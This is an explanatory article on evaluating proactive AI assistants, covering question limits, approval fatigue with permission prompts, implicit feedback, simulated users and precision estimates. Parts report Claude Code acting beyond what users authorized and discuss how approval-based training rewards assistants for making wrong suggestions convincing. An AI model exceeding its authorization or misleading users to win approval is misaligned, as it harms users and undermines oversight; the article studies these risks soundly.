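|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.84 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 36% | 94% | 80% |
| 2 | 1.45 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 72% | 0% |

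Limiting the assistant to one question removes 73% of the burden on the user and keeps 86% of the reward it gets when it can ask without a limit. Most of that reward doesn't depend on the question, since an assistant that asks nothing optional already keeps 72%. Asking without a limit adds 14 points to the reward, and a single question gains about half of them.

The questions that a limit removes add less reward than average for the attention they take. Without a limit, the average model gained 3.5 points of reward per unit of attention cost, but the questions beyond a limit of three added only 1.8 points per unit. A user who would give up more than about two points of reward to avoid one unit of attention cost is better off with the limit, while a user who cares more about the result is better off letting the assistant keep asking.

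Counting each required exchange as one unit reduces the savings to 38%, 27% and 17% for limits of one, two and three. There were between three and four of these exchanges per conversation, and the limits didn't reduce that number. The assistants could also put several questions into one message. Under a limit of one, 64% of their messages contained several questions, up from 53% with no limit, but the number of separate questions still fell by 68%.

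Softer methods worked less well. Instructing the models to ask sparingly reduced the burden on the user by only 16%. A filter that allowed a question only if it was likely to reduce uncertainty about the user's needs by enough didn't reduce the burden at all. The researchers adapted this filter from an earlier method, so the failure may not apply to the original.

Limits suited some tasks better than others. In a separate test, five models searched documents for the answer to a research question, and the simulated user had up to 20 clues. Limits of one to eight questions saved 16% of the cost but lowered the reward by 3.1 points. At the researchers' illustrative price per unit, the saving didn't justify the lower reward.

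### Some models ask better questions

GPT-6-Astra and Grok-4.6 gained between 7 and 8 points of reward per unit of attention cost when they could ask freely. The other six models gained at most 3.3. The number of questions didn't explain the difference. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and scored 5.5 points higher than when it asked nothing, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. General ability didn't explain it either, since Grok-4.3 had the second-highest reward without asking but ranked sixth in gain per unit.

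Setting the same limit on questions for every assistant would be wasteful. With the researchers' illustrative penalty of three points per unit, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

An assistant can also improve its questions by checking them against what the user has already told it. Zhang and colleagues added a review step in which the model reread a record of the user's answers before sending a question. At the same limits, this cut the attention cost by another 13% and lowered the reward by 0.8 points. The review removed 20% of the questions with low value scores but only 5% of those with high ones. Without the record, it removed good and bad questions alike.

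In the shopping tasks, the review sometimes blocked questions by mistake. The assistant would see a list of available waist sizes on a product page and treat it as the answer to which size the shopper wanted. Each shopper held back about seven requirements, and even without a limit the assistants learned only 31% of them. So an assistant can save its user attention by skipping questions she would have wanted it to ask.

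### The number already asked

The formula gives the fifth question the same cost as the first if both are equally clear and useful. In practice, later questions are often less useful because the user has already supplied much of what the assistant needs. Dividing the reported costs by the number of questions gives about 1.42 units per question with a limit of one question and 1.56 with no limit. Part of that difference may come from assistants choosing their questions more carefully under a limit.

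Later questions can lose value by repeating earlier ones. When GPT-6-Astra reviewed its telecoms questions without a lasting record of the user's answers, 36% of its questions about the phone line were repeats, compared with 1% when it had the record.

The formula assumes that a fifth question annoys the user no more than an equally good first one. A user who has seen many prompts may also start approving them without reading them, which takes less of her time but makes her answers less reliable.

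### Simulated users and a model as judge

The simulated customers may have made questions look more valuable than they are, because they held back details until the assistant asked. When Zhang and colleagues reran some tasks with the simulated customers' original instructions, unlimited asking took 47% less attention with GPT-6-Astra and 24% less with GPT-4.1. Limits still saved attention, but the benefits of the review step became less reliable. Nobody knows which kind of simulated customer is closer to a real one.

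The judge is a smaller worry for the main result. On pairs of questions set aside for testing, its choices matched those of human annotators 90% of the time, about as often as the annotators' choices matched each other. It favoured the wording of questions from models made by OpenAI, which also made the judge, so close comparisons between companies' models are uncertain. But the number of questions, which can be counted without a judge, also falls by 70%, 49% and 33% under limits of one, two and three.

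A simulated customer also has no report to go back to after answering a question. The experiment can show that an assistant asked fewer and better questions, but it leaves out the time a user takes to get back to work after an interruption, which Iqbal and Horvitz tried to measure. A real user might lose more time that way than by reading and answering the question.

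## What answers and behaviour reveal

When Ana clicks "yes" to "Shall I add Friday's dinner to your calendar?", the assistant can't tell whether she read the question or clicked only to get back to her report. Before its designers can use her answer as a label for whether the guess was right, they need to know how often people say "yes" to wrong suggestions.

### Approving without reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has a manual mode in which it asks permission before changing files or running commands on its user's computer. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93% and used the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

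A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless and wanted, and a careful reader would approve those too. Anthropic points out that users are much more critical of the plans Claude Code presents before a larger piece of work, and reject 39% of them. Perhaps people read plans more closely, but plans may also be wrong more often, since they contain more to disagree with. We can't tell from the two rates, because nobody knows what share of the commands or the plans should have been approved.

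Anthropic also ran an experiment with a known right answer. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were working in an environment built for the study, with no project of their own to lose, or more careful because they knew that someone was evaluating them. The fall from 17% to 5% may not be due to fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command,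 so the two figures describe different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

Some real users have stopped answering permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used a mode that skips the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. After that click, the program has permission to run later commands that the user never sees, so it would be a mistake to count each one as a new "yes".

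### What a "yes" is worth

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a suggestion is correct once the user has approved it:

P(correct | yes) = c × a / [c × a + (1 − c) × b]

Here c is the probability, before she answered, that the suggestion was correct; a is the share of correct suggestions she approves; and b is the share of wrong ones she approves.

Suppose the invented assistant asks about all 200 of its doubtful suggestions, of which 120 are correct and 80 wrong. The user approves 97% of the correct ones (about 116) and 86% of the wrong ones (about 69). Her approval therefore raises the chance that a suggestion is correct from 60% to 63%. If she approved only 5% of the wrong ones (4), her approval would raise the chance to 97%.

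These rates are illustrative. Anthropic's 97% approval rate covers all prompts, including those for commands the user didn't want, and overlooking a dangerous command is different from agreeing to an unwanted dinner. The table assumes that the user approves 97% of correct suggestions, and varies the approval rate for wrong ones.

| Wrong suggestions she approves | Chance correct after "yes" | Chance correct after "no" |
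|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 47% |
| 86% | 63% | 24% |
| 83% | 64% | 21% |
| 5% | 97% | 5% |

The first three rows correspond roughly to Anthropic's testers late in a session, overall, and early in a session. In all three, a "yes" is almost no evidence that the assistant guessed right. A "no" is more informative in the second and third rows, because a user who approves nearly everything must have had some reason to refuse.

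Refusals can also mislead when most suggestions are correct. Suppose the same user, who approves 86% of wrong suggestions, answers questions about the 800 sure-looking suggestions. She refuses about 3 of the 24 wrong ones. She also refuses 3% of the 776 correct ones, or about 23, perhaps by clicking the wrong button. If the assistant counted every refusal as a wrong suggestion, it would be mistaken about seven times in eight.

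Asking the same question again wouldn't help much. Under Bayes' rule, a second "yes" counts as much as the first only if the two answers are independent given whether the suggestion was correct, and they aren't independent if the user clicks "yes" both times out of habit.

### What the user said "yes" to

Even a careful "yes" may cover less than the assistant assumes. Anthropic uses an automated check to assess whether a user has authorized what Claude Code is about to do. Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real cases in which the assistant had gone further than its user wanted, and the check let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized. One user had asked Claude Code to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a program) but hadn't mentioned overwriting the project's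 history. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action once before.

Ana's "yes" to Friday's dinner could mislead the calendar assistant in the same way. She may not want every dinner on her calendar, and if she read the question as "Are you going?", she may not have confirmed the hour either. "Add dinner, Friday 7 pm, to your work calendar?" takes slightly longer to read, but a "yes" to it is a better label because the assistant has less to infer.

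### When the user can't judge

Some suggestions are hard to evaluate. Ana can check a suggestion for a single dinner at a glance, but if the assistant offers to rearrange all her meetings for the week, she has to think about each one. She may turn the offer down because checking it is too much work, even if the new schedule is better.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, give a formula for this:

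P(accept) = σ(κ × [V − ρ × g(d)])

V is how much better the user would find the proposed state than the present one. The distance d is the size of the change, and g(d) converts it into difficulty. ρ measures how strongly difficulty deters this user, and κ measures how decisively she responds. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the result into a probability.

In their illustration, the value V of a change equals its size d, g(d) is d², κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. A change of size 1 has a net appeal of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the user accepts it 62% of the time. A change of size 3 is worth three times as much to her, but its net appeal is 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, so she accepts it only 18% of the time. An assistant that recorded every rejection as a wrong guess would wrongly conclude that the smaller change was better for her.

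Zhu and colleagues also prove that, under fairly general conditions, the assistant learns most about ρ from the user's answer to a proposal she will probably reject. In the illustration, that proposal is a change of about size 3. An assistant that offers only what it expects her to accept therefore learns little about what she can evaluate.

In tests with simulated users, the assistant wasn't told which goal the user preferred. When proposals were hard to evaluate, a planner that considered how each answer would change its next proposal reached the goal in 51.5% of runs. Another planner, which also estimated the user's preferences and limits but planned only one step ahead, reached it in 21.5%. The simulated users followed the formula exactly, so these figures show what the theory implies but don't test whether people behave that way.

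Zhu and colleagues' formula assumes that the low-effort default answer shifts towards rejection as the change gets bigger. This looks doubtful for permission prompts, because Claude Code's users seem to default to approving, which lets the work continue. If so, they may approve a prompt that is hard to evaluate because approving takes less effort, just as rejecting a sweeping redesign does.

People also differ in what they can detect. In a pilot study reported in *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 21 people three responses from an assistant. One response broke a requirement stated in the task, and another contradicted a source that the participant could open. Six people found the broken requirement and only one found the factual error. If the other 20 had approved of the response with the factual error, nearly all of them would have been sincere but mistaken.

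### Users who say nothing useful

Many users never say whether the assistant guessed right. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which only 3.89% contained feedback. Much of that feedback was as vague as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural".

To find out why, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used conversational assistants for complex tasks. They identified four barriers:

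- **Common ground:** the assistant loses track of the goal, and the user gives up or starts a new conversation.
- **Verifiability:** checking the output takes so much work that the user settles for a quick look.
- **Communication:** the user can tell that something is wrong but can't put it into words.
- **Informativeness:** the user says too little for the assistant to know what to change, often just repeating the request.

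One participant said it was "faster to do it myself than to keep prompting". When someone accepts a poor reply and fixes it elsewhere, the record looks as if the assistant succeeded. Several of the less experienced participants didn't know they could give feedback.

The interviews can't show how common each barrier is, but they suggest that better questions and controls would help. Sharma and colleagues then built a chat interface with features such as comments on particular passages and a panel that helps users work out what they want to say. In a study, 20 participants gave more frequent and better feedback with it than with ordinary ChatGPT.

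### How a question changes the next answer

Asking can also change how carefully the user checks the assistant's later responses. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 180 people, who used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a hotel or buying a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone saw three prepared responses, one that met all the requirements and two that each failed to meet one requirement. For example, a user needed a lock installed within a week and preferred to install it herself. The assistant recommended a lock she could install herself, but it would take two weeks to arrive.

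| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Wrong responses whose error the user reported | 38% | 30% |

The difference in error reporting could easily be due to chance. The result is clearer within the group that answered questions. People in that group reported the error 23% of the time when it was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 37% of the time when it was in another part.

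Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes people feel they have settled that part of the task. But the responses also followed the preferences people had just stated, so people may have accepted them more often because they suited them better. The experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. The calendar assistant could produce either effect by asking "Work or family calendar?" and then putting the dinner on the right calendar but on the wrong Friday.

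The questions made people more likely to accept wrong responses, but also more likely to accept correct ones, so an acceptance was about equally good evidence that a response was correct with or without them. If a response has a 60% chance of being correct, the acceptance rates in the table imply that an acceptance raises that chance to 70% without questions and 69% with them. The location of the error made more difference: an acceptance raises the chance to 66% if any error would be in the part the assistant had asked about, and to 73% if it would be elsewhere.

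So asking users about one thing can't replace checking another. Their satisfaction is an even worse substitute, because it rose even though the prepared responses contained just as many errors.

### Accepting

An assistant that doesn't ask the user depends on implicit signals. Coco, a desktop assistant that watches the user's screen and offers help unprompted, relies heavily on them. It scores its decision to step in as 1 if the user engages with the suggestion and 0 if she rejects it (Shao, Bian and colleagues, *Deep Personalization*, 2026).

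If a user engages with a suggestion, that is good evidence that it caught her interest, but she may open it and find it useless. Similarly, a user who clicks "keep" on a calendar entry may want it as it is, or may plan to correct it later.

People even accept things that they believe are wrong. At the end of their study, Zheng and colleagues showed participants each planted error and asked whether they had noticed it. Participants had kept the faulty paragraph in 24% of the cases where they said they had noticed the error, and in 90% of the cases where they said they had only suspected a problem. These answers rely on memory, and people may have claimed to notice more than they did. But they suggest that acceptance often means "good enough for now", particularly in a study where nobody had to stay in the hotel or use the lock.

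### Editing

An assistant can learn more from an edit than from a click because an edit shows what the user changed. If Ana moves the dinner from 7 pm to 8 pm, she evidently wants the calendar entry, but the assistant may have had the hour wrong. In that case the suggestion was incorrect, even though most of it was useful to her.

But the host may have phoned to move the dinner after the assistant added it, so the entry was correct at the time. Or Ana may have added "bring wine", which corrects nothing. To use an edit as a label, the assistant has to work out whether the user fixed a mistake, responded to new information or added to something she liked.

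Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study could ask for changes in writing, so their reasons are easier to see. Those who hadn't answered questions first named the planted error in their requests on 26% of all responses. They expressed another preference on 19%, and asked for an explanation, more information or more options on 16%. One request could belong to several groups. An assistant that counted every request for a change as a report of an error would therefore have mislabelled many of them.

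### Undoing

Deleting an entry is often the clearest sign that the assistant guessed wrong, but Ana might also delete a correct entry because the host cancelled the dinner or because she had already added it herself.

The bigger problem is that users can't undo mistakes they haven't noticed. Suppose they undo half of the 24 wrong entries among the invented assistant's 800 sure-looking ones, and the assistant counts the rest as correct. It records 12 errors and 788 successes, so it estimates precision for this group at 98.5% when it is really 97%. If users also undo half of the 80 errors among the doubtful entries, the assistant estimates precision for that group at 80% when it is really 60%.

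Suppose that users also delete 12 correct sure-looking entries because their plans fell through. The assistant counts 24 deletions and gets 97%, which is right only by luck. Half of the entries it has labelled "wrong" were correct, and 12 wrong ones are labelled "correct". A developer who needed only the overall figure could still use it, but an assistant that used these labels to learn which emails to act on would be learning from 24 false ones.

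Deletions alone can't show how many errors users leave in place, so the assistant can't correct the figure without some other evidence.

### Ignoring

Most calendar entries probably get no reaction. Ana may be happy with the dinner, may not have seen it, or may have noticed that the entry was unwanted and decided it wasn't worth deleting. The last is most likely with small errors, such as a duplicate birthday.

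If the assistant treated silence as consent, it would have a label for every suggestion, and most would be favourable. Chen and colleagues found personal agents doing something similar by storing ignored proposals as confirmed facts. Treating silence as rejection would be just as arbitrary. It is safest to record no label when the user is silent, but the assistant then has labels only for the suggestions that users reacted to.

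Silence can become more informative over time. If the assistant knows that Ana opened her calendar on Friday afternoon and left the dinner there, it knows she had a chance to see it. This is better evidence that the assistant guessed right than if she had never opened the calendar, though it still doesn't amount to approval.

### When the assistant did nothing

Behaviour can also show when the user wanted help and didn't get it. An assistant that learns from later mail, as LookOut did, could label a message as calendar-related whenever the user opens her calendar soon after reading it. But she might open the calendar to find an excuse for declining an invitation, or because of an unrelated phone call. She might also write a dinner invitation in her paper diary, which leaves no trace on the computer.

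Coco checks the user's past activity for signs that it missed a chance to help, such as the user repeating an operation, getting stuck or asking an AI system for help. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these are possible opportunities, not confirmed preferences. Someone who repeats an operation, for example, may be practising it and not want help.

They then tried Coco with ten people for a week and measured its success with F1, which combines precision and recall. The average rose from 0.199 to 0.515. The calculation used three kinds of event:

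- A thumbs-up counted as a good suggestion.
- A thumbs-down, or dismissing a suggestion without opening it fully, counted as a bad one.
- A direct request for help while Coco was silent counted as a missed chance.

This is encouraging. On the first day, six of the ten participants had received no suggestion they rated helpful. But a suggestion that a participant ignored falls into none of the three groups. As Shao and colleagues note, people may also want help without asking for it, so the score can improve just because they make fewer requests. With five thumbs-up, five dismissals and five requests, F1 is 10/(10 + 5 + 5) = 0.5. If the user stops making requests because she has given up on Coco, F1 rises to 10/(10 + 5) = 0.67. The study had no comparison group with an assistant that didn't adapt, so it can't show how much of the rise came from changes in the participants.

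### Training on approval

Errors in the labels become more serious when developers train the assistant on them. Training on approval makes the assistant more likely to repeat whatever preceded a "yes", and users can say "yes" for reasons other than a correct guess.

In the doubtful group, where 60% of suggestions are correct, the user who approves 97% of correct suggestions and 86% of wrong ones approves 92.6% overall. If the assistant improved so that 70% were correct, her approval rate would rise by only 1.1 percentage points. If it instead made its wrong suggestions as convincing as its correct ones, the rate would rise by 4.4 points, with no improvement in correctness.

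A user who approved only 5% of wrong suggestions would reward the same improvement in correctness with 9.2 points. But an assistant would gain far more by getting her to approve its errors, so careful users don't remove the incentive to mislead.

An assistant can mislead its user without intending to. It might come to write "Added your usual Friday dinner" because entries worded that way get fewer objections, even if the email doesn't justify that much certainty. Zheng and colleagues found that how an assistant behaves before it answers can make people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. One of Sharma and colleagues' interviewees complained that ChatGPT "just tells me what I want to hear", although that impression can't show what caused the behaviour.

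Shao and colleagues warn that an assistant trained only on reactions to its suggestions may learn to make fewer of them, because users can't reject a suggestion it never made. Coco therefore also looks for missed chances to make a suggestion.

### A model that learned from politeness

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when a small language model keeps learning from reactions to its work. Each day the model attempted 30 shopping tasks in a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night the model trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. Kongsilp measured progress with 50 separate shopping tasks, scored from 0 to 100.

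When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, it improved at first and then lost most of the gain. Kongsilp let five models continue for a year, each judging its own work with access to the user's comments. Their average score peaked at 52 around the sixth day and ended at 5.

Kongsilp then used a separate model as the judge and gave it only the user's request and reaction. The judge didn't change during the experiment, so the shopping model couldn't influence how it was judged. This worked fairly well while users reacted plainly. With users who behaved more like people, a second version of the judge scored politeness as approval. In one case, it gave the highest possible score when the shopping model had bought nothing and the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help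 me!" before leaving.

Three of the five shopping models that used this judge each learned from between one and three polite farewells on the first night. The next day they scored between 0 and 3, and they never recovered. They had stopped completing purchases, which was most of what models learned to do in this shop.

A third version of the judge first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result, and ignored it if it wasn't. On recorded reactions, it counted 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as successes, down from 15.8%. Four of five shopping models then scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 scored by models trained on true outcomes. But clear verdicts were rare, so these four models learned from only about two attempts a day. Few of the attempts they learned from were failures, yet by day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22, for reasons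 Kongsilp doesn't know.

Across 97 of the two-week runs, models that learned from a larger share of failures ended with lower scores. That correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces mostly failures. The first night gives a fairer comparison, since every model started at about the same level. Of 20 models with a separate judge, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other 13, 12 ended at 28 or higher, and the one that ended lower never learned from anything.

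Judging reactions better doesn't help when the user doesn't know what happened. In a second setting, the model handled customer service requests, and the simulated customers couldn't see the company's records. They sincerely thanked it for changes it hadn't made correctly, and 80% of the attempts it learned from were failures. Over 30 days, the larger of two models fell from completing 23% of the test tasks to 4%. The same model fell to 13% even when it learned only from true successes, so misplaced thanks don't explain the whole drop. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

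All the users were simulated, and Kongsilp designed the shoppers. The third judge's instructions also contained an example almost identical to the farewell that the second had misjudged, so the third judge's success with those shoppers wasn't an independent test. The models were very small, and larger ones might judge themselves better. The models in the experiment didn't learn to flatter anyone. The experiment shows how training on misread approval can make an assistant worse at its job, which is a simpler failure than learning to mislead.

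Kongsilp recommends learning from a user's verdict only when the user could check the result, and suggests using later actions such as returns and cancellations as further evidence. If the calendar assistant declines an invitation for Ana and she thanks it, she probably hasn't seen whether the message reached the host. If the host wrote the next day to ask what time she would arrive, that would show the message hadn't reached them.

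## Precision when most outcomes are unknown

Careless answers and misread silences make individual labels unreliable. To set that problem aside, suppose that Ana's answers are always true. Most suggestions would still have no label. She might answer questions about a few calendar entries, delete a few others and leave the rest alone. Precision is the share of all suggestions that were right, so any estimate of it includes an assumption about the entries she left alone.

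### The measures and the labels they need

Every message the assistant reads leads to one of four outcomes. A correct suggestion is a true positive (TP) and a wrong one is a false positive (FP). If the assistant suggests nothing, the outcome is a false negative (FN) when the user wanted an entry and a true negative (TN) when she didn't.

The hypothetical assistant has 896 true positives and 104 false positives. Suppose it also read 9,000 messages without suggesting anything, and 224 of them contained an appointment the user wanted.

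| Measure | Formula | Invented assistant | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 896 / 1,000 = 89.6% | Suggestions only |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 896 / 1,120 = 80% | Suggestions and silences |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 104 / 8,880 = 1.2% | Suggestions and silences |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.85 | Suggestions and silences |

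F1 lies closer to the lower of precision and recall. It gives wrong and missed suggestions equal weight, even though a wrong entry wastes 10 minutes of this user's time and a missed one only loses her the 2 minutes she would have saved.

Precision is the easiest of the four to measure because the developer can list every suggestion and ask about some of them. The others also need labels for moments when the assistant made no suggestion. If the assistant asked the user about a random sample of 100 of the 9,000 silent messages, it would find only two or three that she wanted on her calendar. Its estimate of the 224 misses would have a standard error (the typical size of a sampling error) of about 140, so recall could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 91%. Most of the 100 questions would also look absurd to the user, because they would ask whether she had wanted a calendar entry from a newsletter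 or a receipt.

### A judge in place of the user

Researchers who test proactive assistants usually get their labels from someone or something other than the user. For *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) recorded what people did at their computers and turned the recordings into written events, such as "The user searched for 'remote working software'". After each event, an assistant could propose a task or stay silent. Three annotators then accepted the proposal, rejected it, or indicated that no proposal would have been appropriate.

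People couldn't annotate the output of every new model, so Lu and colleagues trained a small language model to imitate the annotators' majority vote. They compared it with GPT-4o on 120 cases left out of the small model's training data.

| Case | GPT-4o agreed with people | Trained judge agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant silent, help needed | 3% | 80% |
| Assistant silent, no help needed | 100% | 87% |
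| Suggestion made, help needed | 100% | 100% |
| Suggestion made, no help needed | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4o labeled almost everything acceptable, including every suggestion that people thought unnecessary. The trained judge's labels matched people's 92% of the time overall, about as often as the annotators' labels matched each other. All the mismatches were in cases where the assistant made no suggestion, so the judge's labels are probably better for estimating precision than recall.

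Lu and colleagues used this judge to score assistants on 233 events from real computer use. GPT-4o, now as the assistant, had 98% recall but only 48% precision. Their best model, which they trained for the task, had 100% and 50%. The recall figures are less impressive than they look because the formula counts a miss only when the assistant stays silent. An assistant that proposes something after every event therefore gets 100%, however poor its proposals are. They also report a "false-alarm" score, but it is the share of suggestions that were wrong, or 1 minus precision. For the invented assistant it would be 10.4%, not 1.2%.

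The labels have a more basic limitation. The annotators read a record of events and decided whether it implied a task the user might want done. This catches pointless suggestions, such as offering to open a terminal for someone who has only switched windows. But annotators would have to give Ana's dinner entry and Ruth's the same label, which would be wrong for one of them. A judge that agrees perfectly with annotators predicts what a sensible onlooker would think the user wanted, which may not be what she wanted.

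Later work with the same benchmark suggests that onlookers often see no single right answer. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the test events by which responses the annotations accept. The annotations require a suggestion for about 24% of events and accept silence for about 51%. That 51% is made up of 14% of events where the annotations reject every suggestion and 37% where they also accept at least one. Events in the 37% don't fit the table of four outcomes, which assumes that the user either wanted help or didn't.

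Liu and colleagues gave 14 language models a small helper program that decides when to make a suggestion and selects the files, websites and other items it should concern. Average F1, measured with Lu and colleagues' judge, rose by 16.7 points. It fell by only 3.2 points when the models had to respond to every event but everything else stayed the same, and by 8.6 points when the timing stayed the same but the items were unrelated. The score therefore seems to depend more on what the assistant proposes than on when it proposes it, so a developer who wants to know whether an assistant interrupts too often should look at more than F1.

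### A simulated user

A language model can also play the user throughout a task. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated phone user a written goal, such as scheduling a meeting that someone proposed by email. The simulated user opens apps and taps through screens while the assistant watches. The assistant can propose a task at any point, and the simulated user accepts or rejects it. Because the goal is in writing, the researchers can also check whether the phone ends up in the right state.

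The acceptance rate plays the part of precision here, and it depends heavily on which model plays the user. Nathani and colleagues tested this on 50 tasks:

| Model playing the user | Claude 4.5 Sonnet as assistant | GPT-5 as assistant | Gemini 3 Flash as assistant | Qwen 3 4B as assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50% | 35% | 33% | 24% |
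| Qwen 3 4B | 80% | 77% | 75% | 76% |

One simulated user accepted 35% of GPT-5's suggestions and another accepted 77%. Claude has the highest acceptance rate in every row, but Gemini and Qwen swap places in the last one, so the ranking of the assistants is not quite as stable as Nathani and colleagues conclude. The ranking by completed tasks changes more. Gemini came third when GPT-5-mini played the user and first when Qwen did. The benchmark therefore helps somewhat in choosing between assistants, but it can't predict what share of suggestions real people would accept.

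Some outcomes are missing even in the simulation. For 18% of Claude's proposals, the simulated user at first gathered more information instead of accepting or rejecting the proposal. In about two thirds of those cases, the simulation reached its limit of ten turns before the user decided.

Real people behave differently from simulated ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer service tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The simulated customers were more cooperative and gave more information at the start. When the assistant made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of objecting. The assistant succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people, and the simulated customers rated its work more favourably than people did.

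*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users made an assistant look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones, so a developer can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount. Customers in both studies had asked for something, so neither study shows directly how simulated users misjudge unrequested suggestions. Still, an overly agreeable customer would probably accept too many of those as well.

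### Labels from the people being helped

Other benchmarks come closer to measuring what users wanted. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of more than 500 hours of computer use, mostly by students. Of 28,528 events, 7,222 involved a language model. The benchmark treats these as the moments when the person wanted help, and tests whether an assistant could have predicted them from what was on the screen beforehand.

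These labels come from users' own behaviour, so nobody has to ask them anything. They also cover the moments when an assistant would have stayed silent, which are needed to measure recall. But a student who struggled alone for an hour is counted as not wanting help. A student who opened a chatbot is counted as wanting it, though she may have preferred to choose when to ask rather than have an assistant speak first.

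Simulated requests for help were also spread more evenly over time than the real ones in the recordings. Tang and colleagues measured this on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean more clustering. Real requests came in bursts and scored 0.79. When a language model decided at the same points in time whether to ask for help, its requests scored 0.17. An assistant that learned its timing from simulated users would therefore predict requests that are spread far too evenly.

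Participants had to do more in the evaluation of *ProAgent* (2025), an assistant that uses data from wearable sensors. They marked the periods when help would have been acceptable to them. These marks are close to labels in the strict sense, but marking a whole day is a considerable burden.

A benchmark can also leave out the outcomes that precision depends on. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a chatbot notices needs that a user has implied but not stated. For example, someone who mentions loading a car for an event might benefit from advice to pack in reverse order of installation. A language model writes the marking criteria before the chatbot replies, so nobody can adjust them to suit the answer. But the researchers score only the 624 points where they believe a chatbot could add something useful. A chatbot that gave unwanted advice everywhere else would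 lose no marks, so the results are closer to recall than to precision.

### How far model judges agree with people

How often model judges agree with people depends on the task, the model and its instructions. *PRISM* (2026) uses the majority vote of three language models to decide whether a user needed help and would have accepted it. On 229 events, this vote matched the consensus of seven volunteers 89.1% of the time. In *ProMemAgent* (2026), GPT-5-mini's judgments of 100 responses matched those of two annotators 95.3% of the time on average.

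Percentages like these can mislead when most cases have the same answer. A judge that approved all 1,000 of the invented assistant's suggestions would agree with the user 89.6% of the time without detecting a single error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The PRISM judge has a kappa of 0.71, so it is much better than a judge that approves everything. That kappa implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 62% of events.

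Results are worse in a related field, software interface design. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), GPT-5.4 approved 43% of the suggested improvements that people had rejected. Telling it to be more conservative raised its kappa, a measure of agreement, only from 0.40 to 0.48, while the experts' kappa with each other was 0.72. If a judge approved every correct calendar entry and 43% of the wrong ones, it would estimate the invented assistant's precision at 94%, when the true figure is 89.6%.

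### Asking only about the doubtful cases

Suppose the developers decide to rely on the user after all. The obvious policy is for the assistant to ask when it is in doubt, as LookOut did. The invented assistant asks about all 200 of its doubtful suggestions and adds the 800 that look certain without asking. The user confirms 120 of the 200, so the labelled suggestions have a precision of 60%.

That figure is accurate for the doubtful group but far too low for the assistant as a whole. Statisticians call this problem selective labelling, meaning that whether a suggestion gets a label depends on something related to whether it was correct. Asking more questions of the same kind wouldn't help, because the assistant would learn more only about its doubtful suggestions.

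To learn about the others it needs *audit questions*, which ask about randomly chosen suggestions in order to measure correctness and not because the assistant is in doubt. Suppose it asks 100 audit questions about the 800 sure-looking suggestions, and 97 turn out to be correct. The simplest way to combine the answers is to pool them:

(120 + 97) / (200 + 100) = 217 / 300 = 72.3%

This is still much too low. Doubtful suggestions make up two thirds of the labels but only a fifth of all suggestions. Each audited suggestion was one of eight that the assistant could have picked, so it should count eight times:

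(1 × 120 + 8 × 97) / (1 × 200 + 8 × 100) = 896 / 1,000 = 89.6%

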